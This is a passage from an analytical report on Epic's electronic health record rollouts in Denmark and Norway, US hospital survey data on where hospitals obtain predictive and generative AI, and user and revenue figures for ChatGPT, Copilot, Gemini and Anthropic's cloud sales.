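Aanestad, Grisot, Hanseth and Vassilakopoulou (2017) collected case studies in *Information Infrastructures within European Health Care*, many of them about electronic prescriptions and patient portals. The editors treat the installed base as something to build on as well as an obstacle. The projects that introduced Epic in Denmark and Norway tried to replace much of the installed base at once.

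### Epic in Denmark

Two of Denmark's five health regions signed a 2.8 billion kroner contract with Epic in December 2013, planning to replace paper and many separate clinical programs with a single record. The system went live in 2016 and 2017 at 12 hospitals serving 2.6 million people, according to Uppsala University. *The Implementation of an Electronic Health Record* (Hertzum and Ellingsen, 2019) uses audit reports and project documents to examine the first of these, Herlev and Gentofte Hospital. The whole hospital was to switch to the new system on one day, as Epic recommends.

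The business case allowed for three weeks of reduced productivity, but productivity still hadn't recovered after 18 months. Adapting Epic to Danish practice took longer than planned, which delayed the training materials, and many staff trained on a different version from the one they later used. In a small survey a month after launch, one of 149 respondents felt adequately prepared. Testers had found 20 critical or severe errors, and the hospital went live before anyone fixed them.

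Some small changes to local practice had important consequences. Epic required information in blood-test orders that the old routine had not, and many orders without it were never sent. Doctors often didn't understand why, and some didn't realise their orders hadn't been sent. Newborns appeared as "Unknown", without their mother's social security number, so staff struggled to identify them. Two patients were injured as a result of Epic in the first three months.

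The hospital also had no data from before the launch for 20 of the project's 26 productivity measures, and it couldn't collect that data afterward. Two years later, auditors still couldn't tell how much of the apparent decline was real and how much came from poor data. Similarly, once everyone uses an AI feature, a hospital that kept no earlier figures can't measure how long the work used to take.

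Hertzum and Ellingsen warn that large early decisions may "freeze" practice, because later changes must fit the regional standard. Denmark's roughly 70 "physician builders", doctors who configure Epic for their colleagues, had less freedom than they expected because local variation conflicted with the aim of standardisation.

Problems after a new system is introduced can be temporary. Cambridge University Hospitals in England switched to Epic in October 2014, and performance in its emergency department fell by 20%. Regulators placed the hospitals in special measures the following year. In September 2016, inspectors rated them good overall and found the records complete and easy to access. The Danish difficulties lasted longer. *Implementing Large-Scale Electronic Health Records* (2022) describes the Danish and Finnish introductions of Epic as still troubled years after launch.

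### Epic in Norway

Central Norway's health authority tried to learn from Denmark. It involved 400 clinicians in 101 workshops, which produced about 4,000 requirements. It signed with Epic in 2019. Its programme, Helseplattformen ("the Health Platform"), was meant to give hospitals, general practitioners, nursing homes and home-care services a shared patient record. According to *The Tension between National and Local Concerns*, the programme was also a pilot for a national goal of one record for each citizen.

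The project plan left little time for local choices. One manager told Hertzum and Ellingsen that Epic would probably raise 8,000 to 12,000 questions about the set-up, typically with ten days to settle each. If the customer missed the deadline, Epic would install its default. This rule keeps a large project moving, but a hospital whose departments can't agree in time ends up with Epic's usual way of working. The Norwegian managers believed that many decisions in Denmark had come too late, so Epic's defaults were used. In *Implementing EHR Suites*, Sand, Hertzum and colleagues interviewed experts and experienced users, who thought the Norwegian configuration process had also run into difficulties.

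St. Olav's Hospital and the city of Trondheim began using the system in 2022. Norway's national auditors concluded in 2024 that its introduction there had threatened patient safety and made treatment less efficient, according to a parliamentary committee report, Stortinget's *Innst. 328 S (2025–2026)* (2026). A board paper estimated that postponing the system at the region's next hospital trust would cost an extra 600 million Norwegian kroner or so. The trust had documented risks to life and health, and Oslo Economics' *Innføring av Helseplattformen i Helse Møre og Romsdal HF* (2024) criticised the board paper for not assessing them fully.

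The programme also ran into the bootstrap problem. *National Integration Components Challenge the Epic Implementation* (Ellingsen et al.) explains that it needed GPs and municipalities to join so that patients' information would be complete, but the GPs were satisfied with their fairly modern systems. Joining would immediately take GPs' time and money, and much of the benefit would go to others. By May 2026 all the region's hospitals and 34 municipalities used the system, but most GPs did not. In a survey by local GP associations that Stortinget cites, 88% of GPs reported extra work because of the system. The associations are critical of the system, so their survey may have attracted critical answers, but the figure had barely changed in a year.

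Municipalities had reasons both to sign and to hold off. The chief executive of Volda, a municipality in the region, warned that signing would tie it to one system for a long time. The same document describes the existing systems as old-fashioned and as offering no potential for better cooperation.

### What leaving would take

The health authority asked the consultancy Sopra Steria what it would cost to replace Epic. *Konsekvensvurdering av systemskifte i Helse Midt-Norge* (2026) estimates that the change would cost 14.2 billion Norwegian kroner and take about seven years, with completion in 2032 or 2033 at the earliest. The total includes a 2.7 billion accounting write-down for money the region has already spent. Members of the right-wing Progress Party, citing evidence from the business school BI, told parliament that the total also includes costs the region would face anyway. They put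 the cost of introducing a new record system closer to 5 billion.

Their objection is economically sound, since only the additional cost should affect the decision, but 5 billion kroner is still a large sum. Sopra Steria had less than three weeks and was not asked to assess how well the system served its users, so its figures are not enough to determine whether leaving would be worthwhile.

The estimate also depends on Sopra Steria's assumption that patient administration and clinical records form one core, which each hospital trust must replace in a single change. Sopra Steria reasons that a gradual change would require extensive integration and duplicate data. Some politicians want a record system whose parts hospitals can replace one at a time. If that is feasible, future changes could be much cheaper, but the region would still have to move to it from a system whose parts depend on one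 another.

By 2026, people had also built new routines around Epic. Staff sent 4.6 million messages through its secure chat in 2025. A patient representative at St. Olav's feared a return to telephone queues and yellow notes, and unions worried about putting staff through another change. Even the Progress Party, which wanted to end the system, noted that every organisation at the parliamentary hearing advised against ending it quickly.

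A majority of the committee asked for an independent study of the costs, risks and safety of Norway's Epic system. Proposals to halt or replace it had already reached parliament in Stortinget's *Innst. 274 S (2023–2024)* and *Innst. 134 S (2024–2025)*. Parliament has voted to keep Epic, in what The Medical Republic's *Lessons from Norway's Epic rollout* calls a "50-50 vote".

### Routines as well as prices

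The economic models and the case studies both suggest that hospitals are likely to keep Epic once they have installed it. In the models, the main factors are prices, contracts and the vendor's strategy. But in Norway, some of the strongest resistance to leaving came from patients and unions, who gain nothing from Epic's sales. They had learned to use the system or feared the disruption of switching to another one.

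An economist could fairly call all of this a switching cost, but its source affects what a regulator can do about it. Regulators can limit access fees or require a platform to open an API, but they can't retrain a ward's staff or quickly give several hundred analysts experience with another system.

Strategy and routine also affect each other. Epic's ten-day rule, a term of the project, can determine how a department works for years. A vendor that sets the defaults for an AI feature has similar influence if busy hospitals leave them unchanged.

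Plantin, Lagoze, Edwards and Sandvig (2018) argue in *Infrastructure Studies Meet Platform Studies in the Age of Google and Facebook* that private platforms can become like infrastructure, while existing infrastructure comes to work more like a platform. Helseplattformen fits both descriptions, because public bodies own the company that runs it, patients depend on it, and a private American company owns the software. The parliamentary committee's majority therefore wanted the independent study to cover national control over health data as well.

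These cases are not a representative sample, because smooth installations attract fewer researchers and no parliamentary hearings. Epic also designed its software for the American market, so some of the work in Denmark and Norway would not be needed in a US hospital. Henfridsson and Bygstad tabulated published studies of digital infrastructure, including failed projects, which allows comparison across cases but still covers only systems that someone chose to study.

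Most of this research also predates generative AI. An embedded model is much easier to replace than a record system, and Emory changed models several times without changing its record system. The case studies are therefore better evidence that the platform will last than that any particular model inside it will.

AI may help keep hospitals on a platform that their staff complain about. In 2025, Central Norway began a two-year programme to make its Epic record system easier to use, partly with AI. The research institute SINTEF has reported early positive results from the programme as a whole, though hospital doctors still struggle with the medication module. If AI makes the system tolerable, the hospitals will have less reason to replace it, and more of their staff will use AI through it.

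## Surveys of where hospitals get their AI

The case studies help explain why hospitals keep their record systems, but the best evidence on where hospitals get their AI comes from a yearly survey by their trade association, the American Hospital Association (AHA). The AHA sends an IT questionnaire to the chief executive of each US hospital and asks the person who knows the hospital's systems best to fill it in. The federal health IT office funds the survey, and its staff publish many of the results.

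Slightly more than half of hospitals respond. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that those that don't are more often small, rural and outside a multi-hospital system. Researchers therefore give extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this corrects only for traits they can observe. For example, a small hospital with nobody free to fill in the form may well use less AI than a small hospital that returned it.

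### Predictive models in 2023 and 2024

The AHA first asked hospitals about AI in 2023, and only about predictive models, which estimate the chance of an event such as a fall or a readmission. Hospitals used these models long before ChatGPT. The survey counted a model only if its output appeared in the EHR or in an app opened from it. Between March and August, 2,547 hospitals (58%) responded.

In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed the answers and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that nearly four in five of these hospitals had models from their EHR developer, 59% had models from a third party and 54% had built their own. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief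 by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), puts the share with models from the EHR developer at 79%.

Hospitals could choose more than one answer. Since 79% used their EHR developer's models and 59% used a third party's, at least 38% must have used both. People often repeat the 79% without the other two figures. Wachter, for example, writes in *Damn it, they're good* that among hospitals implementing AI, 79% "chose tools supplied by their EHR vendor", which a reader could easily mistake for a market share.

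The 2024 figures for predictive models were similar: of the hospitals that used them, 80% had models from their EHR developer, 52% had models from a third party and 50% had their own. Chang and colleagues found that 90% of hospitals with Epic, the market-leading record system, used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals.

Some of the change between years probably comes from how hospitals answered the survey. Among for-profit hospitals that used predictive AI, the share with self-developed models fell from 83% to 43% in one year, and hospitals are unlikely to have scrapped their own software that quickly. If one head office answers for a whole chain, a change in who completes the survey can change dozens of answers at once. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%, which is high for a survey aimed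 at the people who know the systems best.

### Generative AI in 2024

The 2024 survey ran from April to September and had a response rate of 51.5%. Hospitals reported whether they or their health system used a large language model integrated into the EHR, and the question listed ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google Gemini and Nuance DAX as examples. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed answers from 2,174 hospitals and found that 31.5% already used such a model and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

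Hospitals' use of generative AI varied widely by electronic health record vendor. The share using it was 48.8% among Epic hospitals, 15.6% among Oracle hospitals, 14.3% among MEDITECH hospitals and 3.0% among hospitals with CPSI, a smaller vendor.

About 76% of Epic hospitals and 38% of Oracle hospitals either used generative AI or planned to within a year. Epic's software may not account for all of this gap of roughly 37 points, since its customers tend to be larger. The gap shrank to 22 points after Everson and colleagues adjusted for size, finances, experience with predictive AI and other traits. But the adjusted gap may understate the software's effect, because many Epic hospitals gained their experience with predictive AI from Epic's own models.

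### Generative AI in 2025

In 2025 the AHA also asked about AI outside the EHR. The survey ran from April to October, and 2,351 hospitals (55%) responded. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 of them and found that 77% used generative AI.

Hospitals' use of integrated tools nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, slightly above the 56% that their own plans had implied. Richwine and colleagues report that use more than doubled, but they compare a broader 2025 figure with a 2024 figure that covers only integrated tools.

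Among hospitals that used generative AI, the share with a tool from their EHR developer was, by coincidence, also 61%. The table combines Chang and colleagues' figures for 2023 and 2024 with Richwine and colleagues' figures for 2025. Each row covers only hospitals that used that type of AI, and a hospital could name several sources.

| Type of AI and year | EHR developer | Third party | Self-developed |
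|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, 2023 | 79% | 59% | 54% |
| Predictive, 2024 | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| Predictive, 2025 | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative, 2025 | 61% | 85% | 29% |

The rise in third-party predictive models in 2025 may be partly due to the broader question. The 2025 comparison between predictive and generative AI is more reliable, because the same hospitals answered both questions on the same form. Hospitals most commonly got predictive AI from record vendors and generative AI from third parties. Richwine and colleagues suggest that many generative tools depend less on structured data from the record, which makes it easier for third parties to sell them.

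About 47% of all US hospitals had generative AI from their record vendor, and about 65% had it from a third party. Many had both. The record vendor was therefore a main channel for generative AI in 2025, though not the largest.

Among hospitals that used generative AI, those on Epic were 42 percentage points more likely than others to have a tool from their EHR developer, after adjustment for other hospital traits. They were about as likely as others to have a third-party tool, with an estimated difference of 0.3 points. This suggests that Epic was not shutting out other vendors, but it is only weak evidence because a hospital with one third-party tool counts the same as a hospital with ten.

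Hospitals with AI from their EHR developer also reported about 2.5 more uses of AI, out of a list of 16, than hospitals without it. Richwine and colleagues suggest that having tools already in the workflow encourages wider use. Causation could also partly run the other way, since a hospital that uses AI for twelve tasks has more chances to get at least one tool from its EHR developer than one that uses it for two.

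### Which tasks go to the record vendor

The 2025 questionnaire asked, for each task, whether the AI tool came from the EHR developer or another source. That year, 42% of hospitals used AI to draft messages to patients, and 77% of these relied solely on their EHR developer. Among hospitals that used AI for discharge summaries, 67% relied solely on their developer.

About a third of hospitals had a patient chatbot, and 83% of these relied solely on other sources for it. The same was true of 73% of hospitals that used AI to help interpret medical images. Clinical decision support, which gives clinicians advice about a patient's care, was the most mixed category, with 41% of the hospitals that used it drawing on both kinds of source.

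This pattern fits the economic model, in which c is the extra cost of connecting an outside tool. An outside tool that drafts messages to patients must read the patient's chart and show the draft on the record system's screen where the clinician writes the reply. A chatbot that answers questions about parking and opening hours doesn't need either connection. Imaging departments have long had their own software and suppliers. Kienan O'Brien, a director at the venture firm Redesign Health, also says in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights Narrowing Window for Competing With Epic* that Epic has avoided products that might need Food and Drug Administration approval.

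Timing could also explain some of it. Epic announced Emmie, its assistant for patients, more than two years after it began offering message drafts, when the survey was more than half over. A hospital that wanted a chatbot earlier had to find one elsewhere. If c is the main cause, chatbots that need to read the chart should move to the record vendor now that Emmie exists, and simple ones should stay where they are.

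### What "third party" and "EHR developer" leave out

A hospital's answer about where it got a tool doesn't show whose model the tool uses. UW Health, which drafted replies with GPT-4 through Epic, would naturally have answered "our EHR developer". The children's hospital that built InternalGPT on Azure would have answered "self-developed", and a hospital with ChatGPT accounts "a third-party developer". OpenAI's models could therefore appear under all three answers. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing prompts.

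A "third party" can also be a large software company. The questionnaire gives Nuance DAX Copilot as an example of generative AI, and Microsoft owns Nuance. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool from Microsoft is buying from an incumbent platform, though not from its record vendor. The 85% therefore doesn't measure start-ups' share of the market.

The survey's categories are becoming harder to apply. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports five health system leaders' reactions to ChatGPT's new connection to Epic. Under the survey's wording, that product is a third-party tool integrated with the EHR, but respondents may not classify it that way if clinicians open it inside Epic.

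The survey also counts hospitals, not people. A hospital where twelve doctors are trying out a tool gives the same answer as one where every doctor uses it. The survey could also undercount AI use, because the head of IT may not know about every tool a department has bought. In Redesign Health's survey of executives, 43% expected departments to pay for new AI tools at first and the central IT budget to take over later, and another 33% expected departments to keep paying.

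The American Hospital Association (2026) addresses some of these problems in its latest questionnaire. For several tools, such as sepsis alerts, it now asks whether they are in routine use rather than in a pilot. It has also added AI agents to the questionnaire. But it has dropped the question about who developed the hospital's AI, so the 2026 answers will show whether AI came from the EHR developer, but not whether the rest came from another vendor or the hospital itself.

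### Who tests AI on their own patients

Local evaluation is a hospital's own test of an AI tool on its own data. A model that did well in its developer's tests can do badly with a particular hospital's patients, as happened with Epic's early sepsis model. Nong and colleagues found that in 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias (worse performance for some patient groups than others).

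The rates rose in 2024. Chang and colleagues report that 71% of users had evaluated all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, 57% had evaluated them for bias, and 58% monitored them after introducing them. The shares that did so for at least one model were 82%, 74% and 79%, respectively. Between 15% and 21% of hospitals, depending on the question, didn't know.

The 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues show that independent hospitals were the least likely to evaluate all or most of their predictive AI models.

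| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Later monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Market-leading EHR (Epic) | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Any other EHR | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap between system and independent hospitals widened in a year, as the share that tested AI models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and slipped from 44% to 41% among independent ones. An independent hospital has to find its own statistician, while a system can test a model once and share the result among its hospitals. Sharing results saves work, but a test at the system's main hospital may not reveal a problem at its rural ones.

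Nong and colleagues found that hospitals using models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to report local evaluation than those using them for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk. Billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI between 2023 and 2024.

Hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly were slower to adopt generative AI than some that tested less. Everson and colleagues counted three practices: testing most or all models for accuracy, testing them for bias, and monitoring them after introduction. In 2024, 61% of hospitals with one practice already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those with all three. Another 40% of hospitals with all three planned to start within a year, and they may have wanted more evidence first. Only 28% of hospitals with none of the practices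 used generative AI, and most had no plans to start within a year.

After Everson and colleagues adjusted for ownership, hospitals with all three practices were still 12 percentage points less likely than those with one to be already using generative AI rather than planning to. Ownership could explain part of the unadjusted difference, because for-profit hospitals reported high rates of testing and only 6.5% of them used generative AI in 2024.

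All of these rates concern predictive AI. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) also asked about local evaluation of generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers. The question's wording would also limit what those answers could show. The form's examples of accuracy for predictive models are sensitivity and specificity, which are measurable error rates, but its example for generative AI is the "usefulness of generated text". A doctor can find a draft useful because it saves time and still miss a wrong dose in it.

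The hospitals that test AI the least are also catching up in their use of generative AI. In 2025, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment, but their use of generative AI did not differ significantly. If their testing hasn't improved since 2024, many of them depend on the vendor to find faults in the tools they have switched on. Everson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about hospitals that adopt AI quickly and evaluate it little.

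### AI note-taking before and after Epic's entry

The most common use of AI in the 2025 survey was note-taking with an AI scribe, which 73% of all hospitals reported. Fieldwork ended in October, four months before Epic released its own scribe, so most Epic hospitals that used one must have bought it from another company. Note-taking therefore comes close to a natural experiment in what happens when the company that owns the record system enters a market that other companies built.

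Wachter writes that Epic had at first decided not to build a scribe. It formed partnerships with Abridge, a start-up in which it also invested, and with Microsoft's DAX. Abridge and Microsoft could then tell hospitals that their products were easier to connect to Epic. Other scribe companies disputed this and considered the partnerships mostly marketing.

In August 2025, Epic announced at its annual customer meeting that it would offer its own AI scribe. Wachter argues that such announcements, which often come 6 to 12 months before a product is ready, freeze much of the market because hospitals wait to see what Epic will offer. Epic had also begun selling some AI tools as a bundle at one price. A hospital that already pays for the bundle may pay little or nothing for another Epic tool, much like the free tool in the economic example. Wachter advises three companies that may compete with Epic,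 and he uses Epic as a physician.

Epic released the tool, AI Charting, in February 2026. It drafts notes and prepares orders based on the conversation. The day before the release, KLAS had named Abridge the best product in the category, according to MedCity News' *Do Ambient Scribe Startups Have a Future*. Hospitals could thus choose between a top-rated outside product and a new one from their record vendor.

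The independent vendors replied that they do more than write notes. Abridge's chief executive, Shiv Rao, had already described a wider platform of clinical tools after Epic's announcement. The head of DeepScribe told MedCity News that many Epic customers use DeepScribe alongside Epic, and that specialties such as oncology need more than a general tool can offer. These are sales arguments, but the claim about specialties could be tested by checking whether oncologists keep their outside AI scribes longer than family doctors do.

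Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what hospitals intend to do. From October 2025 to March 2026, it surveyed 112 senior executives at health systems that use Epic, mostly before Epic's scribe was available. Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say* reported that 71% of the executives called their organisations "Epic-first", and that 80% of those expected the preference to grow over the next three to five years. Just over half (52%) were interested in Epic's scribe. Only about a quarter were interested in its patient assistant, which matches the AHA finding that hospitals mostly get chatbots elsewhere.

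The executives were still open to other suppliers. On average, 43% of their budget for clinical and administrative software went to outside vendors, and 64% said they were likely to buy from a new start-up. MedCity News' *Epic-First Doesn’t Mean Epic-Only* (2026) emphasized these findings. But about half required an outside product to deliver a "significantly higher" return than Epic's, another 29% wanted a somewhat higher one, and only 18% applied the same standard to both.

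Nearly half of the executives (48%) said that an Epic product being "good enough" swayed them towards it. An AI administrator at a large health system told Wachter that the system would choose an Epic tool worth a B over an outside tool worth an A-minus. Answers like these are a rough measure of c. They suggest that it is large enough to decide many purchases, but they don't show how much of it Epic controls.

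The sample has an unusually high share of for-profit systems. For-profit community systems made up 52% of it, according to Healthcare Innovation, while only 13% of hospitals in the AHA's 2025 survey were for-profit. Non-profit community systems in the sample gave Epic a larger share of their budgets than for-profit ones did (61% against 54%), so a more typical sample might lean further towards Epic, although non-profit systems were also more willing to buy from start-ups. Redesign Health helps launch health companies, so it has its own interest in where they can still sell.

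Stated interest also doesn't always lead to a purchase. Epic said in February that 85% of its customers had deployed generative AI from its Art, Emmie and Penny products. That figure covers everything from message drafts to billing help and could include hospitals that still pay Abridge for notes, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have replaced an outside scribe with Epic's.

Independents could keep growing even if Epic wins many customers. *Health AI spend doubles as providers invest in clinical copilots, front-office AI* (Heath, 2026) reports that healthcare spending on AI has more than doubled in a year. As a precedent, O'Brien recalls that Epic once released an operating-room scheduling module that competed directly with Qventus and LeanTaaS. The module changed how hospitals approached their contracts with the two companies, but both survived by adding new capabilities.

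Epic may benefit from good AI tools no matter who makes them. HLTH's *KLAS Report Finds AI Adoption at Epic Health Systems Improves EHR User* (2026) reports results from KLAS surveys of clinicians at 12 Epic organisations since January 2026. Clinicians who used at least one AI tool gave the record system an average experience score of 72.2, compared with 64.9 for those who used none. Those who already liked the software may have been more willing to try AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.

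The AHA's 2026 survey should give firmer evidence on note-taking. It still includes a question on whether each hospital's tool comes from the EHR developer or another source, so researchers can compare the answers before and after Epic's release. Hospitals on Oracle Health and MEDITECH can serve as a comparison group. If reliance on the EHR developer for note-taking rises much faster among Epic's customers than in the comparison group, Epic's entry is the likely reason.

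## User and revenue figures for direct and platform distribution

Hospitals buy software slowly and under close regulation, so direct use may be far more important elsewhere. Most of the evidence there comes from the companies themselves, which choose when to announce user numbers and publish full accounts only when the law requires it.

### What "main channel" could mean

A channel could be the main one because it reaches the most people, gets the most use, brings in the most money, or is used for the most important decisions.

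These measures can easily rank the two channels differently. In a hypothetical office of 1,000 people, everyone has an AI assistant in their office software, but only 300 use it in a given week, making five requests each. Another 200 use a model developer's own app and make 40 requests each. The platform reaches five times as many people as the app and has more active users, 300 against 200, but the app handles 8,000 requests a week and the platform 1,500. If the employer pays $10 a month for each platform licence and $20 for each app subscription, the platform earns $10,000 a month and the app $4,000.

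The ranking could change again if we consider how important the decisions are. If the finance team uses the platform's assistant to check loan applications, while most requests to the app are about the wording of emails, the platform matters more, even with far fewer requests. User counts don't measure the importance of decisions, which is one reason hospitals deserve more attention than their size alone would suggest.

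Companies also count users over different periods. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user every month, but as a weekly user in only about one week out of four. A licence count can include licences that nobody uses.

### Direct use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figure in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI had announced 900 million users in February. It had passed a billion by the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

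OpenAI said in early December that it had more than 100 million paying users, about 8% of all ChatGPT users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the December figure combines the two groups, paying users rose by roughly 70% in ten months, about twice as fast as users overall.

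Google reported in its February 2026 results that its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. That number has probably risen since, and it isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's, which covers a different period.

Claude's users are harder to count. The research firm Sacra notes that developers can embed Claude in their own products, and a count of the users of Anthropic's app would leave out people who use Claude only through those products.

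OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many "search-like" queries as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Fry. The term covers requests that people would once have typed into a search engine, and OpenAI counts a search each time a question causes ChatGPT to look something up on the web. This definition is OpenAI's own and leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT, such as drafting letters or making images (1.5 billion a week).

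### Microsoft's licences and what people do with them

Microsoft reports most clearly how many customers have its platform and how many also have its AI. In January 2026 it told investors that it had 15 million paid seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft 365 itself had more than 450 million paid business seats. About 3% of those seats therefore had the full assistant, a little over two years after it went on sale.

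The share has grown since, but it's hard to say by how much. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reported in July that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter". This could mean that the total rose to 20 million, about 4% of seats, or that it rose by 20 million, which would make it 8% or more. Either way, a large majority of people with Microsoft's office software had no paid Copilot seat.

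Employers decide whether to pay extra for Copilot, so a low share doesn't show that workers dislike it. The number of paid seats may understate use because it excludes the simpler Copilot chat that Microsoft gives many business customers at no extra charge. It may also overstate use, since an employer can buy a seat for someone who never uses it.

Microsoft looks stronger in the workplace than a comparison with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users suggests. It had 15 million paid seats in January, while OpenAI reported about 9 million paying business users a month later. But some of OpenAI's 50 million individual subscribers must also have used ChatGPT for work.

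Microsoft has started to publish figures that come closer to measuring use. Some Copilot customers now pay through credits, which they spend as AI agents do work for them. The number of customers actively spending credits rose by more than 75% between July and September 2026, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Credit use on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, more than doubled. These are growth rates without a starting number, and a customer is an organisation that may have five people using agents or 50,000. Microsoft was also preparing to switch on usage-based billing by default for some licences, which could account for part of any future increase.

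*Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports cloud revenue of $63.9 billion for the same quarter, but that total combines AI with email, storage and ordinary office subscriptions, so it is little help in estimating revenue from AI alone.

The most useful comparison would come from workers who have both Copilot and ChatGPT, because they can choose between them. Amgen, a drug company, is an early example. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Amgen had planned to give Copilot to 20,000 staff, then expanded its use of ChatGPT about a year later, partly because of employee feedback. Amgen still found Copilot useful with Outlook and Teams, which fits the economic model earlier in the report, where the platform's advantage is largest for tasks that need the platform's data. But a company that buys a second tool has probably found the first lacking, so evidence from firms like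 Amgen would tend to make Copilot look worse than it is.

A proper study would give a random group of employees free access to both ChatGPT and Copilot and record which one they open for each task. It would need to run for several months, because many people already know ChatGPT from home and few know Copilot.

### Google, Meta and the new Siri

Google trains frontier models and also owns some of the world's most widely used software, so the distinction between developer and platform doesn't fit it well. Someone who downloads the Gemini app onto an iPhone is using a developer's own app, but the same app comes preinstalled on many phones that run Google's own Android system. The app's 750 million users include both people who downloaded it and people whose phones came with it.

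Google also puts Gemini models into its search engine. In July 2025 it said that AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users. That was well over twice as many as the Gemini app had seven months later. The difference is mostly because people choose to open the app to get an answer from a model, while someone who searches for a train time may be shown an AI summary and scroll past it.

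OpenAI's 20% figure allows a rough comparison of volume. ChatGPT handles about 20 search-like queries for every 100 searches on Google. If Google shows an AI summary on more than 20% of its searches, it delivers more AI answers to such queries than ChatGPT. Google could well exceed that share and still have less influence, because ChatGPT users have asked for the answer and often ask follow-up questions.

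The number of customers who have Gemini in Workspace, Google's office software, is an even weaker guide to how many use it. Since early 2025 Google has included Gemini in its standard business plans instead of selling it separately, and it raised the price of those plans. Nearly every business subscriber therefore has Gemini and pays for it. Microsoft sells Copilot seats separately, so those seats at least show that an employer thought the assistant worth buying.

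Meta also trains its own models and offers Meta AI in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In May 2025 it claimed that the assistant had a billion monthly users. WhatsApp puts Meta AI in the search bar, which people also use to find old conversations. Someone who taps a suggested question there once a month could count as a user without having looked for an AI model.

Siri is a clearer case of platform distribution, because the developer and the platform are rivals. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini. Apple planned to use those models in a more personal Siri, due that year. It said its AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and its Private Cloud Compute servers. Google supplies the underlying model, but Apple owns the assistant and decides what it can do on the phone.

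Apple had about 2.5 billion active devices that January. The number of potential Gemini users is smaller, because many people own several devices and older iPhones can't run Apple's AI features. Even a count of people with the new Siri would include those who use it only to set a timer. For a comparison with ChatGPT, Apple would have to report how many people make Siri requests that need the new model.

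OpenAI has also used Apple's platform since December 2024, when Siri became able to pass questions to ChatGPT. A single weekly total for ChatGPT doesn't show how many people first came to it that way. These companies' totals also can't be added together, because the same person may use ChatGPT, Copilot and AI summaries in Google.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes through the clouds

Revenue figures are more reliable than user counts, especially in a share prospectus, where a company can be sued over a misleading number. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

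The table shows total revenue and the share that came through cloud partners. The revenue figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The shares for 2023 to 2025 come from *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), and the 2026 share comes from *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others and are approximate.

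| Period | Revenue | Share through clouds | Through clouds | Other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $120 million | $260 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives the 48% figure for January to September. The figure is more likely to cover the first half of the year, because Anthropic added its third-quarter results only in a later version of the filing.

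The clouds' share of sales quadrupled in two years, then barely rose between 2025 and the first half of 2026. The share sold through Amazon and Google may have fallen, because the earlier figure (47%) covers only those two companies, while the later one (48%) covers cloud marketplaces in general, which could include Microsoft's.

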